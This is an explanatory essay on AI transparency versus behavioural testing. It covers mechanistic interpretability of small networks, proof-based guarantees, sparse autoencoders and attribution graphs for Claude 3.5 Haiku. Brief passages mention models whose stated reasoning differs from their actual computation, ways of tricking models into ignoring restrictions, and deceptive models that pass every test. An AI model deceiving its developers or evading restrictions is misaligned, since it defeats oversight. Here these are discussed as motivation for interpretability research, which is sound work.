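# Can AI Decisions Be Made Completely Transparent, and Can Testing Behaviour Across Inputs Take Its Place?

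## What complete transparency would require, and the proposal to study behaviour instead

Transparency in artificial intelligence is the degree to which people can find out why a system produces its outputs. It matters because lenders, employers and courts use AI systems to make decisions about people, and the most capable systems do not follow rules that anyone wrote down. Many researchers doubt that anyone will ever describe the whole decision process of a large AI model in a form people can follow. Some of them propose instead to change the inputs, record how the output changes, and build the explanation from that. Whether this can replace a full account depends on what a full account would have to contain and what people want the explanation for.

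### Networks, weights and written reasoning

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Researchers call the units neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. The number that comes out is called an activation. For example, if a unit receives 2 and 3, and its weights for them are 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is above zero, so the activation is also 0.4. The weights stay the same once training is over, while the activations change with every input.

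Nobody chooses the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, describes how a training algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the strength of its connections when the output is wrong. In an image-recognition network, early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or objects, although no programmer specified these features.

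A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word across enormous quantities of writing. An excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) points out that these models start with nothing like a dictionary and are never given one. They develop a system for representing meanings that AI researchers took a while to work out, because no researcher had designed it.

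Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a strained defence of each line. A model with written reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. A chain of thought is more output from the same network, so it is closer to a person's own account of a choice than to a recording of the brain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists among the problems its researchers look for cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what the model is actually doing.

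### Four meanings of "transparent"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the word. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, still found no broadly agreed definitions of the field's main terms. "Transparency" has at least four meanings, and a person can have one kind of transparency without the others.

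One requirement is access to the weights. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace the data behind language models, classifies models as "transparent" if their developers disclose the architecture and weights, and as opaque if they don't. Someone with white-box access can read and alter the weights and activations. Most customers of most AI companies have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs.

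A description of the computation, by contrast, explains what the numbers do, including which activations respond to what and how later layers use them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for such descriptions. Researchers studying image networks, for example, found a neuron that responds to cars and traced how it uses other neurons to check for wheels in the lower part of the picture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts this work in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

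Even a correct description may be too long for anyone to use. Under Lipton's strictest test, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. By that standard, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton concludes that a very deep decision tree, or a weighted sum with a huge number of terms, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Mittelstadt considers this kind of whole-model understanding practical only for relatively simple models. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that a useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model yet keep everything relevant to the decision.

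The last meaning is predictability. Mittelstadt reports that some researchers call a model interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict what it will do. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals. An office worker who has used the same spam filter for years may predict its decisions well without knowing how it works.

Having all of a model's weights gives someone access to its computation but does not explain it. They can repeat every multiplication, but a list of billions of multiplications would be unreadable and would not include what any of them is for. They can also run the model on any input and see the output, but this reveals nothing about inputs that nobody has run. Anthropic has all the weights of its own models, yet its interpretability team writes of large language models, in introducing Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really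 knows how they work internally". According to Amodei's essay, when a model summarises a financial document, its developers cannot say precisely why it chose certain words over others, and they cannot meaningfully predict whether it will behave in harmful ways that they did not intend. His account calls for some caution because he was arguing for more research of a kind that Anthropic sells itself on, but a company gains little by admitting that it does not understand its own product. Interpretability methods have improved since then, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as giving only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make these models interesting.

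Complete transparency means having an account of everything in a model that determines its outputs, accurate on every input and short enough for a person to follow. Anyone who had this account could also predict the outputs. It is hard to meet all these requirements together. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a system which performs well in a sufficiently complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

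### The argument for studying behaviour

The case for giving up on complete transparency and studying behaviour in its place runs as follows.

1. Large models are too complex for anyone to give a full account of them that a person could follow.
2. Human brains are equally opaque. Nobody can trace a decision through the neurons of the person who made it.
3. People nevertheless judge one another's reasoning, by the reasons others give and by their conduct across different situations.
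4. Therefore reasons and conduct across situations can serve for judging AI as well.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, gave an early public version of this proposal at the University of New South Wales in June 2017. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, Norvig drew on psychology to say that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Norvig then imagined being turned down for a loan and told that the reason was too little collateral. That might be true, or the lender might have disliked the applicant's skin colour, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Looking at decisions across a wide variety of cases, however, can reveal a bias that no single decision shows. Norvig added that engineers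 can go further with a machine, because they have it in front of them and can ask "what if the input was a little bit different".

Norvig's proposal contains two methods. The first is to look for a pattern in past decisions, but the applicants differ in income, debts and much else besides skin colour, so somebody has to allow for those differences. The second is an experiment, which changes one input, keeps everything else fixed and runs the system again. This is input variation, and a statement of which changes would and would not alter the output is a behavioural explanation. As Norvig argued, a single loan refusal with a stated reason does not show whether skin colour affected the decision. Resubmitting a single application with only the skin colour changed can reveal a good deal about whether it did.

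Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took a more radical position in a 2018 interview with *Wired*, arguing that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform and not insist on explanations of how they work. The remark drew many objections, and even a sympathetic column, Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton*, acknowledged that a range of experts had explained why he was wrong. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that the view that regulation should rest on performance and behaviour is not widely shared. One reply it reports is that people want explanations mainly for ethics and trust, and only secondarily to meet regulatory requirements.

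Measuring performance is also a weaker tool than varying inputs, as a medical case retold by Lipton shows. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The pattern would therefore have raised the model's accuracy score, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given those patients low priority. A tester could have found the problem quickly by changing the asthma entry in one patient's record from "no" to "yes" and watching the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to test asthma.

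*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, makes the argument most carefully. They examined when American law requires people to explain themselves and what it accepts as an explanation. They found that the law requires much less than an account of the mechanism. An explanation covers the main factors in a decision, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. People can answer these questions without following signals through neurons, so they argue that the questions can be answered for a machine without following "the flow of bits". To find out whether race played a part in a loan decision, for example, an investigator can change only the race in the application and see whether the answer changes.

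They also define the idea in a way that someone can check. For an application *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the system's decision and *e*(*x*) the decision that the explanation would lead an observer to expect. The explanation is faithful around *x* if *e* and *f* agree on *x* and on slightly altered versions of it. An auditor can count how often they agree and list the cases where they do not. The explanation only has to hold for similar cases. An explanation of how doctors treated a frail, elderly patient should hold for a similar patient who is a little less frail, but it need not hold for a young patient with cancer.

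The two kinds of evidence in premise 3, the reasons people give and their conduct, are not equally strong. Norvig himself cast doubt on the reasons, and if they are often invented after the fact, the conclusion depends mostly on conduct. Conduct is easier to test in machines, since an engineer can run the same system on the same application a thousand times with one detail changed, while a loan officer would notice the repetition. But the comparison with people leaves out accountability. In *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, a reply to Norvig published within weeks, the statistician Roger Peng (2017) pointed out that societies have ways of holding people accountable for their decisions but no general agreement on whom to hold accountable for a machine's. Peng also questioned Norvig's suggestion that engineers might train a second system to explain the outputs of the first. If a more understandable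 model can predict what the opaque one will do, Peng asked, why not use the understandable one? Whether people and machines should meet the same standard is a separate dispute.

### What the substitute would be for

Whether testing behaviour can take the place of transparency depends on why people want transparency, because different purposes call for different evidence. Four purposes matter most here.

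Somebody who wants to contest a loan refusal needs an explanation that is accurate about their case and others close to it. Lipton adds that the explanation has to make claims that could turn out to be false, and that there has to be some way to revise the decision if they are. An applicant who is told that income was the deciding factor, and whose income then rises, can reasonably expect a different answer. Statistics about other applicants cannot provide this kind of explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that such evidence cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular decision.

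Detecting bias, by contrast, requires knowing how a system treats a group, and some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate. The main difficulty is that information about race or sex can enter a decision by many routes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that an AI system can reconstruct a person's age, gender or social class from shopping records, so deleting the entries for those traits does not necessarily remove their influence. For the same reason, an investigator who changes only the entry marked "gender" may leave many other clues in place. The test is harder to construct with photographs, since it needs a second face that matches the original in every respect except gender.

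Predicting what a system will do in new situations means extrapolating from the cases people have tried, and Norvig acknowledges the risk. His podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Peter Norvig*, covers image classifiers that seemed close to human performance until researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make them fail. Norvig thinks "cat" is best pictured as a thin, winding path through a space of a million dimensions, where a small step off the path in any direction leads somewhere unknown. People instead imagine a flat map with a region for cats, a region for dogs and a small doubtful patch between them. If he is right, good behaviour on a thousand inputs gives less assurance about the next one than it would with a person.

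The fourth purpose is ruling out rare harmful behaviour, such as a model giving instructions for a weapon in response to an unusual phrasing, or deceiving its developers. One example is enough to prove that the behaviour exists, but ruling it out would require knowing something about every input, including those nobody has thought of. Amodei observes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and that the only way to find one is to stumble on it by trying. Deception is even harder to rule out. Amodei compares testing for it from the outside to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them, which may be of some use but is plainly unreliable. More tests of the same kind may not help, because a deceptive model could behave well in all of them.

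## A small network whose whole computation was worked out

Researchers have come close to complete transparency for a few very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they fully reverse-engineered how the best-known of these networks adds two numbers. The network is a transformer, like large language models, but it has only one layer. In that layer, an attention step gathers information from different parts of the input, and 512 neurons then process it. The layer sizes imply about 226,000 weights.

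The input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign. The correct output is their sum modulo 113, the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, so the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training inputs right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other inputs rose to nearly 100%. Memorised answers cannot explain that, so the network must have learned a general method.

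### Addition as rotation

The method treats the numbers 0 to 112 as angles, spaced evenly around a circle like the hours on a clock. Turning by the angle for one number and then by the angle for another gives the angle for their sum. If the total passes a full turn, the count starts again from zero, which has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network does this in three steps.

1. The first weights turn each number into a point on the circle, which they represent by the cosine and sine of its angle. Call the two angles *A* and *B*.
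2. The attention step and the neurons compute the cosine and sine of *A* + *B*, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*, and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.
3. The last weights give every possible answer a score. An answer with the angle *C* scores cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*, which equals cos(*A* + *B* − *C*). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *C* is the same angle as *A* + *B*. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

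For example, suppose the sum is 9 + 7 on a 12-hour clock. Each hour covers 30°, so 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 7 is at 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120°, the angle for 4 o'clock, so the answer 4 scores 1. The answers 3 and 5 score 0.87 each, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The method picks 4, which is correct because 16 − 12 = 4.

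With 113 numbers on a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a small error could put one of them ahead. The network avoids this by using five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. On the 14-place circle, the next number up is about 45° away and scores only 0.71. The number 8 higher than the right answer scores 0.998 on that circle, because 8 × 14 = 112, one place short of a full turn. But it is farther from the right answer on the other four circles. If all five circles count equally, its total score is about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

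### How the researchers checked the account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that values throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then examined the last weights, which convert the neurons' activations into scores. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles, reproduce these weights with an error below 0.55%. Each signal the weights extract from the neurons is close to a cosine or sine of *A* + *B*, and that single term accounts for 93% to 98% of the signal's variation.

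Patterns like these could be a by-product of some other method, so the more convincing evidence comes from altering the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula based on one circle. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the error rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the error sharply, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions through which the waves reach the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

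The account is incomplete in some details. The formula for the scores explains 95% of their variation, and 79 neurons do not fit the simple pattern well. So "fully" describes the method the network uses to get its answers, not every number it computes along the way. The work also took a great deal of manual effort, for a task that the authors describe as solved by a single circuit.

Looking inside the network also revealed a change that testing its answers would have missed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the error on both the training and test questions stayed flat while the circular method gradually formed in the weights. The researchers tracked this by measuring how well the network did when they kept only the five frequencies. They could do so only because they already knew the finished method, so someone watching such a network for the first time could not have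 used this measurement as a warning.

### Same answers, different methods

Another network that gives the same answers may reach them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A version with fixed attention used another method, the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway point between 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8, at 240°. Doubling that angle gives 480°, which is the same as 120°, or 4 o'clock.

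The Pizza method cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on the clock, even when their sums differ. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction, and the same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. More generally, the score for the right answer shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. The network compensates by using several circles, which are weak for different pairs of numbers. It answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

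A tester who saw only the answers could not tell a well-trained Clock from a well-trained Pizza, but one who also saw the scores behind the answers could. The tester would compare pairs of numbers that have the same sum but lie different distances apart, to see whether the score depends on the distance. Zhong and colleagues used this as one of their two main measures, and it requires no access to the weights. Varying the inputs can therefore distinguish the two methods if the tester already knows both, but it could not have produced the description of either method by itself.

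Some of their networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used neither method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task, so the differences may matter less at a higher level of description. Learning how a particular network computes its answers still requires examining that network.

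### Measuring completeness with proofs

The percentage of variation explained does not show how much the unexplained remainder matters. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation of a network to prove that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. They then judge the proof by how close that guaranteed share comes to the true accuracy and by how little calculation the proof needs. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method assesses both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

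The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. They all use much the same method. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the weight, and the network then copies that number to the output. Copying is unreliable only when the largest number is about 6 or lower, which happens in only about 0.01% of inputs.

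The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off, with figures from Gross and colleagues:

| Proof strategy | Calculations needed | Values left unexplained | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | about 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its parts and check each one | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
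| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

Running every input requires no understanding of the network. The middle strategy uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on inputs that mix them. This cuts the calculation by more than 99.999% and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest of the three proofs also relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. When the researchers dropped a technique that made good use of this explanation, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the proof was about as long. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

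The missing 30 percentage points come from the parts that the explanation leaves out, not from mistakes by the network. Most of these parts are small and look like noise, but a proof has to account for them, either by calculating their effect exactly, which makes the proof long, or by assuming the worst case, which makes the guarantee weak. Suppose that ten parts each shift a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is perhaps 0.3. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1.0, and it fails if the right answer leads by only 0.5.

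In a real network these allowances also multiply from one part to the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that together determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that people could follow for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, even a correct account of a network's method will often leave a remainder that can only be calculated, which would be a serious obstacle to complete transparency.

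### When testing every input is enough

The method in the top row of the table is purely behavioural, and it gives the best guarantee. The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can run them all and produce a list of answers that is accurate on every input. A person can summarise the list by saying that the network gives the sum modulo 113, apart from any errors on the list. Nobody needs trigonometry to predict what the network will do or to rule out a rare bad answer. For these two purposes, testing can fully replace transparency when the inputs are few.

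The list doesn't show how the network gets its answers, so it is not transparency in the full sense. It doesn't help predict the effect of changing the weights, and a newly trained network needs a new list. An explanation of the method can carry over to other networks, as it did across the 151 networks of Gross and colleagues, but the calculations must be repeated for each one.

The main limit is the number of inputs. Four numbers between 0 and 63 make about 16.8 million combinations, and Gross and colleagues chose four because it was the longest input they could feasibly check in full. A fifth number would bring the total to more than a billion. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could run, so testers have to choose a sample.

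### A chip that was already understood

If checking every input is impossible, one alternative is to record everything inside the system and look for patterns. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip, recording the state of every transistor and wire, and applied standard neuroscience methods as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

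They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Transistors that only one game happened to need carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, but someone who did not know the chip might conclude that they were "Donkey Kong transistors".

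The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of those examined directly set it. A statistical method for finding which regions influence others got some connections right and missed others. Another method recovered the chip's clock signal and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but finding them did not reveal how it processes information. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concludes that the methods found interesting structure but did not describe the steps that an electrical engineering student would learn.

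Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain. Their experiment was also handicapped because starting a game involves many operations at once. They note that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, as the addition network does. Deleting parts of a system is a good way to test an explanation but a poor way to find one, and Nanda and colleagues already had a precise hypothesis that predicted which parts they could remove without harm.

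Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and could change anything in the chip, but that was not enough to explain it, just as having a model's weights is not enough to explain the model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the main obstacle to a theory of how networks learn is complexity, not opacity.

### How far the methods have scaled

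Since 2025, researchers have tried to extend both full explanations and proofs to other networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of test networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network its researchers "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, they had not fully explained a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

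This seems to conflict with the success on the addition network, which has some 500 times as many weights. Part of the reason is that ARC uses a different standard. It asks for an explanation that estimates the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without trying out examples. To count as full understanding, the explanation must also leave very little to coincidence. Relying on two quantities being almost equal, for example, counts as a coincidence, and the total amount of coincidence must not exceed the amount of selection that training applied. The tasks also differ, since modular addition has a neat mathematical structure and a few waves describe most of what the weights do.

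ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of the 432-weight network's 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far. They used this to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it, so it shows a good way to do the task without fully explaining how the trained network does it.

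Researchers have partial results for much larger networks. One method splits a network's weights into simple components, only a few of which matter for any given input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Bushnaq and colleagues had scaled it to a transformer with 28 million weights, not counting those that convert words into numbers and back. The method would have to scale by several more orders of magnitude to handle the most advanced language models. After the weights are split, someone still has to work out what the components do together.

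Researchers used to write each proof by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically, using a second network that translates the first one's activations into more understandable features. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gives a meaningful guarantee for the neurons within one layer, but across the whole model the possible errors accumulate and become too large for the guarantee to be useful.

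Other researchers have proved guarantees that cover only inputs close to a chosen example. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for statements about where a transformer's attention goes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study simpler networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a language model. They prove limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Their models include GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and others with up to two billion weights. In GPT-2, the differences grow in the later layers, and attacks that search for bad cases confirm that the stand-ins become less accurate there. Ladner and Althoff had to examine each layer separately because tools for this kind of proof cannot yet handle a whole language model.

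## Large language models: how much has been explained

The addition network is tiny and performs one task, while a leading language model has terabytes of weights and can translate, write software and answer legal questions. One argument that such a model cannot be fully explained starts from its size.

### The compression argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers want a description detailed enough to cover a huge model and short enough for a person to keep in mind. That would mean shrinking terabytes at least a billionfold, to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If anyone could do this, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

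The addition network fits this reasoning, since a one-line program can replace all its weights. Nobody has written a short program that does what a language model does. Hinton made a similar point in 2018, quoted in the essay, about software that spots pedestrians in images. He argued that if simple rules could do the job, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

A summary also tends to keep the common patterns and drop the exceptions. The spelling rule "i before e, except after c" works for "believe" and "receive" but fails for "weird" and "seize". Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of a model's complexity handles cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in these cases. They cite Bob Rehder of New York University, who warned that looking for explanations leads learners towards general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

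They also compare language models with other complex systems. When a system has huge numbers of weakly connected parts, scientists usually study higher-level patterns. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

Findings up to 2025 gave further reason for doubt. In 2021, researchers found an apparent theme in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. When they used a different collection of texts, the same neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did a single task. They found a group of neurons that seemed to be responsible for it, but the group performed worse when the task's format changed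 slightly.

### Does the account have to be short?

A model's weights reproduce its outputs exactly, so an accurate account need be no longer than the weights file, and it may be much shorter. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. A long account can also be easy to understand in each of its parts. A telephone directory can't be shortened very much, but every entry is easy to understand, and the facts that a language model has memorised may be similar. The compression argument is therefore a convincing reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain a model, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a very long account could.

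Engineers already maintain programs with millions of lines of code that no single person has read in full, by searching for the part they need. A searchable account of a language model would fall short of complete transparency, because nobody could follow all of it. It could still help an applicant find out why a lender's model refused them, since only the parts involved in that decision matter. It would be less useful for ruling out rare harmful behaviour, because a search finds only what somebody thought to look for, and ruling out such behaviour would require checking every entry and every way the entries can combine.

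*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) suggests in passing that it may one day be enough for other AI systems, rather than people, to understand a model's parts. People would then depend on AI systems that nobody had fully explained either. They could check these systems by asking them to predict how the model will respond to new inputs and comparing the predictions with what happens. But then they would be trusting the systems because of their record, which is also the reason for trusting a model that has passed many behavioural tests.

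The comparison with the weather supports studying language models at a higher level more than it supports giving up. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because temperature and pressure summarise what the molecules do, and known equations connect those quantities. Nobody has yet found equally good summaries for language models. Hendrycks and Hiscott hope to find them inside the model and favour representation engineering, in which researchers identify patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress those patterns. This requires white-box access, so even these critics of mechanistic interpretability do not propose relying on behaviour alone.

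Hinton's point about pedestrians concerns rules that would work for every picture. There could still be a short explanation of why a network found a pedestrian in a particular picture. In much of the recent work on language models, researchers look for this narrower kind of explanation, one output at a time.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

To explain an output, researchers have to choose the parts of the explanation. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern across several neurons for each concept.

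Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two neurons. Many networks allow negative activations, so this one could use (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for clouds. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adds the results. If the input contains only a cat, the check for cats gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If it contains a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for cats and cars each give a weaker 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme works only if the concepts seldom occur together. A person who looks at either neuron alone sees a mixture of concepts.

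A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then converts the features back into the original activations. Its training minimises a total that is roughly

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (number of active features),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The second term keeps nearly all the features at zero for any given input. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn the two activations into three features, one for each concept. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label.

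The resulting list of features depends partly on the researchers' choices. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the number of features as a "knob" for adjusting the resolution. A larger set shows finer distinctions but is harder to understand.

The rebuilt activations are also imperfect, and small errors can make a model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's real activations with those rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq added that most papers made this decline look smaller than it was by reporting it on a linear scale. As models improve, each further gain in prediction takes far more computing power, so the same numerical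 drop is equivalent to losing much more computing power in a good model than in a bad one.

### How researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a related tool to trace individual outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Ameisen and colleagues described the five-step method.

1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses features that are mostly at zero, but it predicts what each layer of neurons will do with its input. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. About 235 of them were active at each token, meaning each word or piece of a word.
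2. For the prompt they wanted to study, they corrected the substitute until its outputs matched the original's exactly. They added back the remaining error at every point. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output.
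4. They removed the features with little influence. This typically left a tenth of them and lost about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Many graphs still had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers grouped similar features by hand.
5. They tested the account on the original model, by suppressing or strengthening a group of features and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

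Because of the corrections, an exact match on the studied prompt is weak evidence that the substitute is good. When the researchers ran a substitute without corrections for a smaller research model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because they had left out prompts that the original got wrong and those where it was very confident. For Haiku, the substitute's error in reproducing the output of the neuron layers was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the smaller model.

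Two systems can also give the same output by different means, as the Clock and the Pizza do. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing the activations in the corrected substitute and the original in the same way. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. For many prompts, the missing part is the most important part of the computation. Researchers have since developed a way to trace some of it.

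### What the tracing found

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of tasks. When they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Austin through features for Texas, and a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

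Testers would have had trouble settling this by varying inputs alone. They could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" and see the answer change to "Sacramento", but a model that had memorised the answer for every large city would pass the same test.

In another case, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. In a random sample of 25 poems, when the researchers inserted features for a different word at the line break, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the substitute model lacked the right features or because the model does not always choose its rhymes in advance.

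In the addition example, 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total of about 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for adding 6 and 9 indicated that the total ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

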